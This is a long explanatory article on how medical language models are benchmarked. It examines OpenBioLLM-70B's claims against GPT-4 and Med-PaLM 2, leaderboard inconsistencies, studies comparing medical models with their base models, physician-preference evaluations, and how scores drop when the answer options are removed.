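These calculations treat the two models' mistakes as unrelated. Both models answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong, so the true margins of error are somewhat narrower. Comparing the models question by question would show how much narrower, but that requires each model's individual answers, and a copied row has only percentages. Singhal and colleagues had warned that PubMedQA and the MMLU subsets are small. The card reports some scores to three decimal places but gives no margins of error.

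The card lists OpenBioLLM-70B at 93.197% on medical genetics, but no whole number of correct answers out of 100 produces that score. Five other scores, including those for PubMedQA and anatomy, don't match any whole number of correct answers on the standard tests either. The scores could be averages over many runs, come from slightly different sets of questions, or contain typing errors. The discrepancies are too small to affect the ranking, but nobody can reproduce the exact figures with a single run on the standard tests.

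### The missing row and the missing data

Saama built OpenBioLLM-70B by fine-tuning Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose open-weight model from Meta. The fine-tuning included direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred one. All of the fine-tuning ran on eight graphics processors, a tiny fraction of the hardware Meta needed to build the original model.

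The obvious comparison is therefore with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but the card gives no scores for it. Without them, a reader can't tell how much of the 86.06 came from Saama's medical training. One of the first people to reply to the announcement on Hugging Face asked whether the new model beat the one it was built from. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) re-tested the two and found them roughly level in some of its comparisons.

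Another reader asked about BioMistral-7B's PubMedQA score, which is 77.5% on the card. The reader recalled that BioMistral's developers got this score after fine-tuning, but Saama describes everything outside the Med-PaLM rows as zero-shot in its note. If the reader was right, the table mixes more methods than Saama disclosed there.

Saama has disclosed little about the training data. It says a team spent three years assembling the data with medical experts, and that the data covers more than 3,000 healthcare topics. On the card, Saama promises to release a sample in a paper still listed as "coming soon". Without the data, outsiders can't check whether it includes test questions, a problem known as contamination, or whether Saama used MedMCQA's public training questions. Using those would have been legitimate, and Google did so with Med-PaLM 2, but it would help explain why MedMCQA is the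 only test on which Saama's model has a clear lead.

### The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard

The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face announced in April 2024, uses the same nine tests as Saama. Ankit Pal led the development of both OpenBioLLM, one of the leaderboard's top models, and MedMCQA, one of its tests. He is also listed first among the leaderboard's creators. He was open about these roles, and anyone can download the model and retest it, which is a decent safeguard.

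A developer enters a model on the *Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard* by uploading its parameters to a public page, checking that standard software can load them, and filling in a form. The leaderboard's computers then run the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free testing software from the research group EleutherAI. The leaderboard's settings file specifies nine tasks, no worked examples in the prompt, and accuracy as the measure.

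For multiple-choice questions like these, the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and takes the most probable one as its answer. Because the model doesn't write a reply, it can't reason in writing, but it also can't lose marks for rambling. The leaderboard then averages the nine scores and ranks the models by the average.

Runs of this kind are repeatable. A September 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard* lists Meta's Llama-3-8B twice, with the weights stored at different precision, and the mean scores are 69.90 and 69.81.

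Copied rows are less reliable. The leaderboard's rows for GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 come from the 2023 papers, as they do on Saama's card. Its GPT-4 mean is 82.97 instead of 82.85 because two of the nine scores are 5-shot, though the accompanying note describes the row as zero-shot. OpenBioLLM-8B, the smaller version of Saama's 70B model, also appears twice. One row repeats the card's figures, with a mean of 72.50. The other has a mean of 71.73, and each of its scores matches a whole number of correct answers, as it would after an ordinary run.

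At the top of the ranking in the same copy, an 8-billion-parameter model called medllama3-v20 has a mean of 90.01, six points ahead of Med-PaLM 2. Version 16 of that model averages 70.10, close to other models of its size. Prior exposure to the test questions could produce a jump like that, but the scores alone are not enough to establish whether it did.

A 10.7-billion-parameter model ties with it for first place, also listed at 90.01. But that model's nine scores average only 88.8, and three of them are identical to OpenBioLLM-70B's, including the impossible 93.2% on 100 genetics questions. This looks like a data-entry error, perhaps made when someone created the copy. A developer could still take a screenshot of that page and truthfully say that the model ranks first on it.

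### Four other claims

The comparison with GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 was common in 2023 and 2024, and developers put it together in several ways.

*MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) makes a more modest claim than Saama's, saying that its model "is within 5% of GPT-4 and 10% of Med-PaLM-2". The researchers continued training Llama-2-70B on about 48 billion tokens of medical papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines, with 1% general text mixed in to prevent the model from losing what it had already learned.

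The claim can hold only for an average over several tests. On four-option MedQA, Meditron's best score is 70.2%, 11 points below GPT-4's 5-shot score and 16 below Med-PaLM 2's best. Hernández Cano and colleagues also copied the rival models' scores. They listed Med-PaLM 2's MedQA result under the five-option version, whereas Nori and colleagues list it under the four-option version.

Meditron's own MedQA score depends heavily on who measured it and how:

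| Meditron-70B on four-option MedQA | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Saama's card | 57.1 |
| Five examples, no fine-tuning on exam questions | 59.8 |
| After fine-tuning on exam questions | 65.4 |
| The same, with written reasoning | 67.8 |
| The same, with a vote of five | 70.2 |

Meditron's developers quote the bottom row, while Saama compared the top row with OpenBioLLM-70B's 78.16%. Both figures may be accurate. To their credit, Hernández Cano and colleagues included the row that Saama left out, in which Llama-2-70B, with the same fine-tuning and voting, averaged 69.2%, against Meditron's 72.0%. These averages can't be compared with those reported by others, because they count MedQA twice, once with four options and once with five, and use nine MMLU subjects instead of the usual six.

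The first version of *Me LLaMA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that the Me-LLaMA models beat GPT-4 on three of eight datasets, including MedQA. Their best zero-shot accuracy on MedQA was 49.9%, while Nori and colleagues had measured GPT-4 at 78.9% with a zero-shot prompt.

Both can be true only if GPT-4 did far worse in this team's own test, which they apparently ran themselves. Their other results suggest how that might happen. In the same zero-shot test, Meditron-70B and the plain Llama-2-70B each scored 0.0% on MedQA. Blind guessing would get 20% or 25%, so the models almost certainly failed to answer in the expected form. After fine-tuning on the task, Meditron scored 61.9%, slightly above Me-LLaMA's 60.6%. A similar mismatch may have lowered GPT-4's score. Testing a rival model yourself can therefore produce a less accurate score than copying a published one.

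The software company Writer released Palmyra-Med-70B in June 2024. On the model's Hugging Face card, Writer claims a mean of 85.87% on nine biomedical tests, ahead of GPT-4, Med-PaLM 2 and "a medically trained human test-taker", whom it doesn't identify. Writer calls the result state-of-the-art, although Saama had announced 86.06% for OpenBioLLM-70B a month earlier. Both companies' cards describe the training data as a custom medical instruction set and list clinical knowledge, medical genetics and PubMedQA as strengths, although OpenBioLLM-70B scored slightly below Med-PaLM 2 on PubMedQA.

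John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, announced a mean of 87.35, which it says it obtained with the leaderboard's own test software. The undated announcement doesn't give the model's score on each test, so readers can't recalculate the average, and the September 2025 copy of the leaderboard has no entry with that mean.

The company also presents a smaller model as the first with 7 billion parameters to beat GPT-4 on PubMedQA, by 78.4% to 75.2%. That gap is 16 questions on a 500-question test, which is less than the margin of error of about 5 points on the difference. Saama's own table also lists Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, at 75.4%, already above GPT-4. Mistral-7B scored only 50.8% on MedQA, 28 points below GPT-4, so beating GPT-4 on PubMedQA evidently doesn't show much medical knowledge.

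### The advice against clinical use, and the case for the tables

Below the results on OpenBioLLM-70B's model card, Saama strongly advises against using the model for patient care, clinical decision support or any other professional medical purpose, because nobody had rigorously tested it in randomised trials or real healthcare settings and its answers may be inaccurate or biased. Writer gives much the same advice about Palmyra-Med. Hernández Cano and colleagues recommend against deploying Meditron in medical applications without further testing, including randomised trials. The leaderboard's organisers say that no regulator has approved the models on it.

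A developer can consistently claim a record exam score and advise doctors not to use the model, but the claim encourages the use that the warning discourages. In the sample code on its model card, Saama tells the model that it is an experienced healthcare expert, then asks it how to split a 3 mg or 4 mg pill, apparently the blood thinner warfarin, to get a 2.5 mg dose. That is a patient's question, and a wrong answer could cause bleeding or a clot. Saama's website announcement includes the comparison with GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 but not the warning. John Snow Labs goes further and sells subscribers access to its models for production use.

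When the leaderboard appeared, Techzine reported that critics thought the gap between answering medical questions and practising medicine was too wide, and that Hugging Face's own researchers agreed.

The tables are still useful. They are cheap to produce because a computer marks the answers instead of a doctor. They are also public, and because Saama published all nine scores, anyone can find the weaknesses in its average. Others can repeat the tests on open-weight models. A small team without a hospital or a panel of physicians can have its model tested on the same terms as everyone else's, which would be hard to arrange any other way.

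Exam scores are also useful for identifying models that perform poorly. ClinicalGPT, another medical model on Saama's model card, scored 26.1% on MedQA, about what random guessing would give. Someone choosing a model for a research project can quickly rule it out. Weighting, prompts and luck can't explain a difference of 20 or 30 points.

All this helps least with claims about GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2, because the differences are a few points and outsiders can't rerun the two reference models. Developers of newer test collections avoid part of the problem by running every model themselves. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, covers 20 tests, with tasks ranging from answering patients' questions to finding errors in clinical notes. Sophont ran 46 models for the first release, and the top three, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B-A22B Thinking, were all general-purpose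 models.

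## What comparisons on equal terms show

Saama built OpenBioLLM-70B from Llama-3-70B-Instruct but left the original model out of its table. Other researchers have since compared the two, and have compared other medical models with the models they were built from. A fair comparison has to give each model a prompt that suits it, score both the same way, and use enough questions to tell a real difference from luck.

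### Medical models and the models they came from

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven open-weight medical models, each with the general-purpose base model it was built from. The models in each pair had the same design and size and differed only in medical training. The 13 tests were MedQA with four options and with five, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and nine MMLU subjects.

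A prompt that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so the researchers tuned the prompt for each model separately. They tried all 110 combinations of 11 prompt layouts and 10 sets of three solved examples on up to 500 questions from outside the test, and kept the one that scored highest for that model. If a developer had recommended a layout, the researchers used it and varied only the examples.

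To decide whether a difference was real, they used the bootstrap. They drew a random sample of questions from the test, the same size as the test and with repeats allowed, and subtracted the other model's accuracy on that sample from the medical model's. They did this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences all lay above zero, they counted a win for the medical model. If it all lay below zero, they counted a loss, and otherwise a tie. Both models are scored on the same questions in each sample, so the method accounts for mistakes the models share.

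*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the study, lists the results for each model. The results below are numbers of tests instead of percentages. Clinical-Camel-70B has only 11 tests because its developers had trained it on MedQA questions.

| Medical model | Base model | Zero-shot: wins, ties, losses | 3-shot: wins, ties, losses |
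|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1, 9, 3 | 4, 9, 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0, 8, 5 | 0, 9, 4 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | 3, 7, 1 | 0, 7, 4 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | 0, 6, 7 | 1, 8, 4 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0, 9, 4 | 0, 3, 10 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4, 9, 0 | 6, 7, 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0, 2, 11 | 0, 1, 12 |
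| **All** | | **8, 50, 31** | **11, 44, 34** |

With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12% of the comparisons, tied about half and lost 38%. Only BioMistral-7B won more tests than it lost both with and without examples, and its accuracy was fairly low. OpenBioLLM-70B beat its base model on four tests when both got examples, but with zero-shot prompts, which Saama used for its table, it won one test and lost three. Most of the average score that Saama compared with GPT-4's therefore seems to have come from Meta's base model.

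Many of the losses probably had little to do with medicine. A model got credit only if its text matched exactly one option, so a model that repeated the whole list or wrote something ambiguous was marked wrong. When the models had to choose among the option letters instead, the 3-shot totals became 10 wins, 66 ties and 13 losses. The ties are also hard to interpret, because most of the 13 tests are small MMLU subjects, where a gap of several points can be due to chance. Overall, the results suggest that medical training made little consistent difference to these models.

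The same study shows how easily a developer could have found the opposite. In the 3-shot setting, when both models got the prompts chosen for Clinical-Camel-70B, it won six of its 11 tests against Llama-2-70B and lost none. When each model got its own tuned prompts, Clinical-Camel-70B won none and lost four. On MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, the best prompts for the two models had the same instruction and differed only in layout. Clinical-Camel-70B's had the word "Question" between double asterisks, followed by an equals sign, while Llama-2-70B's had three hash signs before the word and a colon after it.

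Jeong and colleagues then tuned the prompt only for the medical model in all seven pairs and counted any lead, however small, as a win. The medical models' zero-shot win rate rose from 9% to 74%. This kind of advantage can arise without cheating, because a team that spends months with its own model will naturally find prompts that suit it and may give the other model whatever prompt is at hand.

The expanded study also covers text that doctors wrote about real patients. Some tasks required the models to work out what an abbreviation meant, and others to determine whether a hospital note described a patient with diabetes or asthma. When given three examples, the ten medical models won 8 of 30 comparisons with their base models, tied 5 and lost 17. Without examples, Med42-v1-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B did much better than their base model, Llama-2-70B. But Llama-2-70B had never been trained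 to follow instructions, so part of their advantage may have come from following the instructions better.

Medical training did help when the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on questions from the test's own training set. On the exam questions and PubMedQA, the medical models then won 14 of 26 comparisons and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 points. On the clinical notes, 68 of 75 comparisons were ties. Jeong and colleagues suggest that medical training had little to add because developers often already train general-purpose models on articles from PubMed, the main source for most of these medical models.

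### Newer medical models gain more

Those results apply to models from 2023 and 2024, some of which were built on weak base models. In *Evaluating the Medical Knowledge of Open LLMs* (January 2024), Abraham and Adams scored 22 open models with the same software. Meditron-70B did worse than two general-purpose models, Qwen-72b and the much smaller Yi-34b. Llama-2-70B, the base model for Meditron, also did worse than both, and Abraham and Adams concluded that developers should try medical training on better base models.

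Google has since done that with MedGemma, a family of medical models built from its general-purpose Gemma 3. The cleanest test of the smallest one is *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026). Buskila gave MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B the same prompt, asked each model all 1,273 MedQA questions three times, and took its most common answer to each question. MedGemma scored 6.8 points higher, a clear gain, though Buskila didn't tune the prompt for each model as Jeong's team had.

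*Medmarks*, whose authors include staff of the medical AI company Sophont, reports similar results across 19 tests with checkable answers. It ranks models by win rate, a measure of how each model does against the others in the collection. MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.502, compared with 0.461 for its base model, and the 4B version improved on its base by a similar amount. The largest medical model, Baichuan-M3, was level with its base model on these tests (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly ahead on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). For another medical model, AntAngelMed, the paper gives two pairs of figures, one showing a gain of 0.035 and the other almost none.

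The gain also depends on the task. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. When the models had source material, neither experts nor model judges (language models that grade other models' answers) found a significant difference between MedGemma and Gemma. When the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, the model judges rated MedGemma higher. This suggests that medical training mainly adds facts, so it helps less when the prompt already contains them. Buskila's results don't fully fit this interpretation, because adding explanations from MedMCQA to the prompt didn't significantly help either model.

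*BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical models still did worse on real clinical text than their general-purpose counterparts, though MedGemma 27B and Baichuan-M2 were among the more promising medical models. It attributes the lower performance to outdated base models and training data that came mostly from journals instead of patient records.

A medical model can improve on its base model and still score below a newer general-purpose model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the medical models MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B scored about 17% and 20% higher than their base models. But Qwen3-8B, which had no extra medical training, had the highest average in the comparison. Medical training is probably most useful where a hospital can run only a modest-sized model. In experiments with the Qwen2.5 family, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) found that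 more training on medical text steadily narrowed the gap between smaller models and larger general-purpose ones.

### Two studies of the tools doctors use

Many doctors use products such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, or UpToDate Expert AI, rather than open-weight models. On June 12, 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared these two products with three general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

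The study had three parts. The first used 500 MedQA questions, and the second used 500 tasks from HealthBench, an OpenAI test of open-ended health conversations. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers worried the general-purpose models had seen these public questions in training. The researchers then added a third part, with 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians took part in the grading, with three rating each answer without knowing which system had produced it.

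The general-purpose models came out ahead in all three parts. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* and The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* give these scores:

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
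| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, GPT-5.2 answered 23 more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a difference that chance would not easily explain. On the real queries, physicians rated the general-purpose models higher for correctness, completeness and clarity.

OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology. It said the study had "irredeemable methodological flaws" and that the researchers had not disclosed a conflict of interest. According to the company, they had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house tool and been refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce the study, and that it lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. The objection about reproduction is fair, because the researchers published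 sample questions and their grading scheme but not all 100 queries.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, thought the real queries were among its most convincing parts. She also pointed out that general-purpose models write more fluently, which would help them when physicians rate an answer as a whole.

A second study that June got the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 real queries, each in the physician's own specialty. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness,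 quality of sources and ease of checking.

The queries came from OpenEvidence's own platform, so they were questions its users already thought it could answer. The company also ran the surveys and, according to Spichak, paid the physicians, though none of the authors works there. Feng and colleagues checked for some of the obvious biases. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians without an account, and even smaller on HealthBench questions, but it didn't disappear. Every system also did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

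The evidence is split on whether a doctor should choose a general-purpose model or a medical tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only general-purpose model in both studies, beat OpenEvidence in one and lost to it in the other. The source of the questions, the graders and updates to OpenEvidence could all have contributed to the different results. Neither study isolates the effect of medical training, because OpenEvidence is a complete product that nobody outside the company can compare with a version that lacks the medical parts.

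### Other tests of what doctors prefer

John Snow Labs, the company that announced a leaderboard mean of 87.35, has published a more careful comparison. In Kocaman's (2025) *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, doctors compared answers from GPT-4o and the company's medical models without knowing which was which. Doctors had written 500 new cases, so no model could have seen them in training. The tasks were summarising clinical text, extracting facts from patient notes, and answering questions about research and general medicine.

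Doctors preferred the company's small model, with 8 billion parameters, to GPT-4o "45% to 92% more often" for factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. These figures are relative, so if doctors had preferred GPT-4o in 25 cases out of 100, "92% more often" would mean they preferred the small model in 48 and judged the other 27 to be ties. On open-ended medical questions, the models did about equally well.

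The company developed the method, chose the tasks, assembled the panel and sells the winning model. Conciseness was one of the three criteria, which suits a model tuned to write short summaries. The result is still plausible, because summarising a note is a narrow task with a set style, and a small model can learn it well without knowing more medicine than GPT-4o.

On MedArena, a website run by Stanford researchers, clinicians rather than developers choose the task. They type in their own question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. By April 2025 the site had collected more than 1,200 preferences from over 300 clinicians, covering 11 models from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) ranks Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking first and GPT-4o second, but the votes average only about 22 for each of the 55 possible pairs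 of models.

MedArena tests whether exam scores predict which models clinicians prefer, though it doesn't compare medical models with general-purpose ones. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o there, although its preview version had scored 96% on MedQA against GPT-4o's 88%. Only 38% of the queries were about the kind of medical knowledge that exams test. The rest were mostly about treatment decisions, particular cases, paperwork and explaining things to patients. Clinicians' votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, since Stanford HAI found that bold text and lists significantly affected which answer they chose.

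### How far models have moved past the 2023 scores

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models themselves in September 2026, using the same prompt for each. The table shows seven of them, with the 2023 scores from the original papers underneath. The 2026 MedMCQA scores are for a sample of 1,000 questions.

| Accuracy (%) | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
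| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7 | 83.8 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0 | 81.8 | 77.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9 | 74.1 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 58.4 | 77.8 |
| *GPT-4-base, 5-shot (2023)* | 86.1 | 73.7 | 77.4 |
| *Med-PaLM 2, best result (2023)* | 86.5 | 72.3 | 81.8 |
| *GPT-4 with Medprompt (2023)* | 90.2 | 79.1 | 82.0 |

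Ten of the fourteen models beat both GPT-4's 86.1% and Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% on MedQA, and eight beat GPT-4 with Medprompt. One of the eight is Qwen 3.5 9B, a small, free, general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters and no special medical training. A developer who announces in 2026 that a medical model "outperforms GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2" on MedQA is therefore claiming a result that Qwen 3.5 9B also achieves.

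The best scores on PubMedQA have hardly changed. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that the best score of 2026, 81.6%, is barely above the 81.2% they list for GPT-4. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the 81.2% matches none of the scores that Nori and colleagues published for GPT-4. The 77.4% they list for Med-PaLM 2 is GPT-4-base's score, so the two entries may be swapped. The best score of 2026 is slightly below the scores that the original papers report for Med-PaLM 2 and for GPT-4 with Medprompt.

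These runs also show how much the choice of base model matters. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, and Qwen 3.5 9B, released in March 2026, are close in size but 24 points apart on MedQA. That gap is more than three times the 6.8 points that medical training added in Buskila's test. MedGemma 27B, which has three times as many parameters as Qwen 3.5 9B, beat it by one question on MedQA but by more than five points on MedMCQA.

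The MedGemma scores warrant caution because two studies of MedGemma 4B got MedQA results 32 points apart. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 85.6%, while Buskila measured 53.3%. Nananukul and Kejriwal accessed the model through an outside hosting service, and the two studies used different prompts. Either difference could have contributed to the gap, which is nearly five times the gain from medical training that Buskila measured.

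The differences between the four leading models are too small to mean much. Their 95% intervals overlap on every test, and on MedQA the first and fourth are nine questions apart. A new model that scored 95% would have the highest MedQA score in the table by about four questions.

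## How scores change when choices, wording or images are altered

As of September 2026, the best models choose the answer marked correct on about 95% of MedQA questions. A person with that score would almost certainly know the medicine, but a model may be relying on something else. Researchers check for this by changing part of a question, asking it again and counting how many more answers are wrong. Some changes remove help that a patient never gives a doctor, such as a list of four diagnoses that includes the right one. Others leave the medical content unchanged, such as replacing a drug's brand name with its generic name, so a model that knows the medicine should score the same.

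### Choosing correctly without knowing the answer

The invented 24-year-old woman described earlier has burning urination, fever, flank pain and white-cell casts in her urine. The options are cystitis, pyelonephritis, a kidney stone and a strained muscle. A model that can't interpret white-cell casts can still rule out the strained muscle, which wouldn't make urination burn, and probably the stone, which doesn't usually cause a fever on its own. It then has an even chance of guessing correctly between the two infections.

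A model might also be able to pick "pyelonephritis" from the answer choices but be unable to produce it without them. Or it may have learned only that "white-cell casts" and "pyelonephritis" often appear close together in medical writing, in which case it can pick the answer without using any other details about the patient.

Doctors do some of this too. Ruling things out is a large part of diagnosis, and experienced doctors recognise patterns quickly. But the exam supplies a list of possible answers, which doctors have to come up with themselves when they see real patients.

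Without the answer options, the question becomes "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and the model has to write "pyelonephritis". If it writes "urinary tract infection", the answer is true but leaves out that the infection has reached the kidney, which is what the question was testing. A marker then has to decide whether to accept it. Removing the options therefore makes the question harder and the marking less certain, and either change can lower the score.

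### The same questions without their options

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested a smaller and a larger model each from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Mistral and Google, whose two were the MedGemma medical models. OpenAI and Qwen don't disclose the size of their larger models, so the researchers added an open-weight model of known size from each, bringing the total to fourteen. The 3,076 questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a set of 303 US-style cases posted online since April 2022. Every model got the same prompts and ran at temperature 0, at which a model picks the most probable next token instead of sampling.

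Each model first answered the questions in their usual form, then answered the 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets again without the options. The researchers left PubMedQA out of the second round because its answers are always yes, no or maybe, even when they aren't listed. To test separately for prior exposure to the questions, the researchers showed a model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the question.

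Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 marked the free-text answers, since they couldn't be marked by comparing letters. It received the question, the text of the correct option and the model's answer, and returned a verdict with a short reason. The mean score of the twelve paired models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

| Accuracy on 2,576 questions (%) | With options | Without options | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
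| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6 | 60.7 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9 | 60.0 | 28.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 27.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4 | 49.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| **Mean of the twelve** | **82.3** | **50.9** | **31.3** |

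Newer and larger models kept more of their scores when the answer options were removed. GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, kept about 73% of its score, while Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, kept 48%. On MedQA alone, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 76.5% without the options, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 scored with them in 2023.

Blind guessing explains only part of the gain from seeing the answer options. A model that can answer 50.9% of the questions without options and guesses among four options on the rest would score 0.509 + 0.491 × 1/4, or about 63%. If it could always narrow the rest down to two options, it would score about 75%. The actual mean with options was 82.3%, so the models must have chosen the right answer to nearly two thirds of the questions they had failed without options, assuming they still got the others right.

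Some of the drop in scores without answer options probably reflects partial knowledge, which is enough to recognise the answer but not to produce it. People with partial knowledge would also score lower without options. Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't test doctors or students on the open questions, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. The licensing exam's 60% pass mark doesn't apply to these questions.

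### Were the open questions fair?

Examiners write many questions to be read with their options. One MedMCQA question in the study asks for "the true statement" about a lower molar in a child. Without the options, many true statements would answer it, but only one matches the answer key. Nananukul and Kejriwal used all 2,576 questions, without removing those that depend on their options. Scores fell most on MedMCQA, which has short questions, dropping about 36 points compared with 29 on MedQA.

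A question can also have more than one good answer. If two next steps are defensible, the examiner lists only one of them. A model tested without the answer choices may give the other and receive no credit.

The researchers checked the model they used as a judge. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong option. They also hired a licensed veterinarian as an expert to review 50 verdicts, half of them acceptances and half rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and called the other borderline because the model being tested had answered "DNA damage" where the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA.

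The reviewer's agreement with all 25 rejections is reassuring, but finding no errors in 25 cases is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 12%. The judge rejected about half of all answers, so wrongful rejections could account for about six of the 31 points. The reviewer also saw the answer key each time, so the review was a better check on whether an answer matched the key than on whether a physician would have accepted it.

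*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* offers a fairer version of the experiment. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, gathered 38,431 questions with five options each from official exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. For their open-ended test they kept only questions that a candidate could answer from the text alone. Four of their 21 models also appear in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study:

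| Model | Loss on the unfiltered questions (points) | Polish exams, with options (%) | Polish exams, open questions (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 30 | 72.2 | 52.3 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 37 | 63.1 | 42.7 | 20 |
| MedGemma 27B | 38 | 60.0 | 43.3 | 17 |
| MedGemma 4B | 40 | 43.4 | 23.4 | 20 |

The gap on the filtered questions is about half the size of the 31-point fall for three of the models and two thirds for Qwen 3.5 35B, which suggests that unsuitable questions caused a good part of that fall. The comparison is rough because the exams are different and mostly in Polish, and the scores with options cover all the exam questions, not just those that also work without options. Qwen3.5-122B, the strongest model in the study, scored 75.1% with options and 63.1% on the open questions.

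Some bad questions remained after filtering. Six medical experts rated answers to a sample of the open questions, and in 167 of 1,200 ratings they rejected the question as unclear or invalid.

The same experts provided a stricter check on the model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of 743 answers with usable ratings, the experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270, a difference of about seven percentage points. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found answers that used nonexistent medical terms, were less specific than the reference answer, or added something wrong to a correct reply. Lasik and colleagues conclude that the judge relied more on overlap with the reference answer, while the doctors paid more attention to clinical errors.

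Because a lenient judge makes the open-ended scores too high and bad questions make them too low, neither study shows exactly how far scores would fall with good questions and doctors marking the answers. The drop would very likely be well below 31 points for the best models, but still large enough to matter to anyone who reads a multiple-choice score as the share of cases a model can solve unaided.

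### Do medical models depend more on the options?

Scores fell most for the two MedGemma models, and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes a model rely more on the answer options. If so, multiple-choice comparisons would overstate how well medical models perform against others, and developers use these comparisons to advertise them.

Their own data give some reasons for doubt. On MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, about the average. The MedGemma models also seem to have written very little when they had no answer options. Prompt and answer together averaged roughly 180 tokens per question for MedGemma 27B and 210 for MedGemma 4B, much of it the question itself, compared with about 1,950 for Qwen 3.7 Plus. Models usually score higher when they write down their reasoning, so the medical models may have lost points because they answered straight away.

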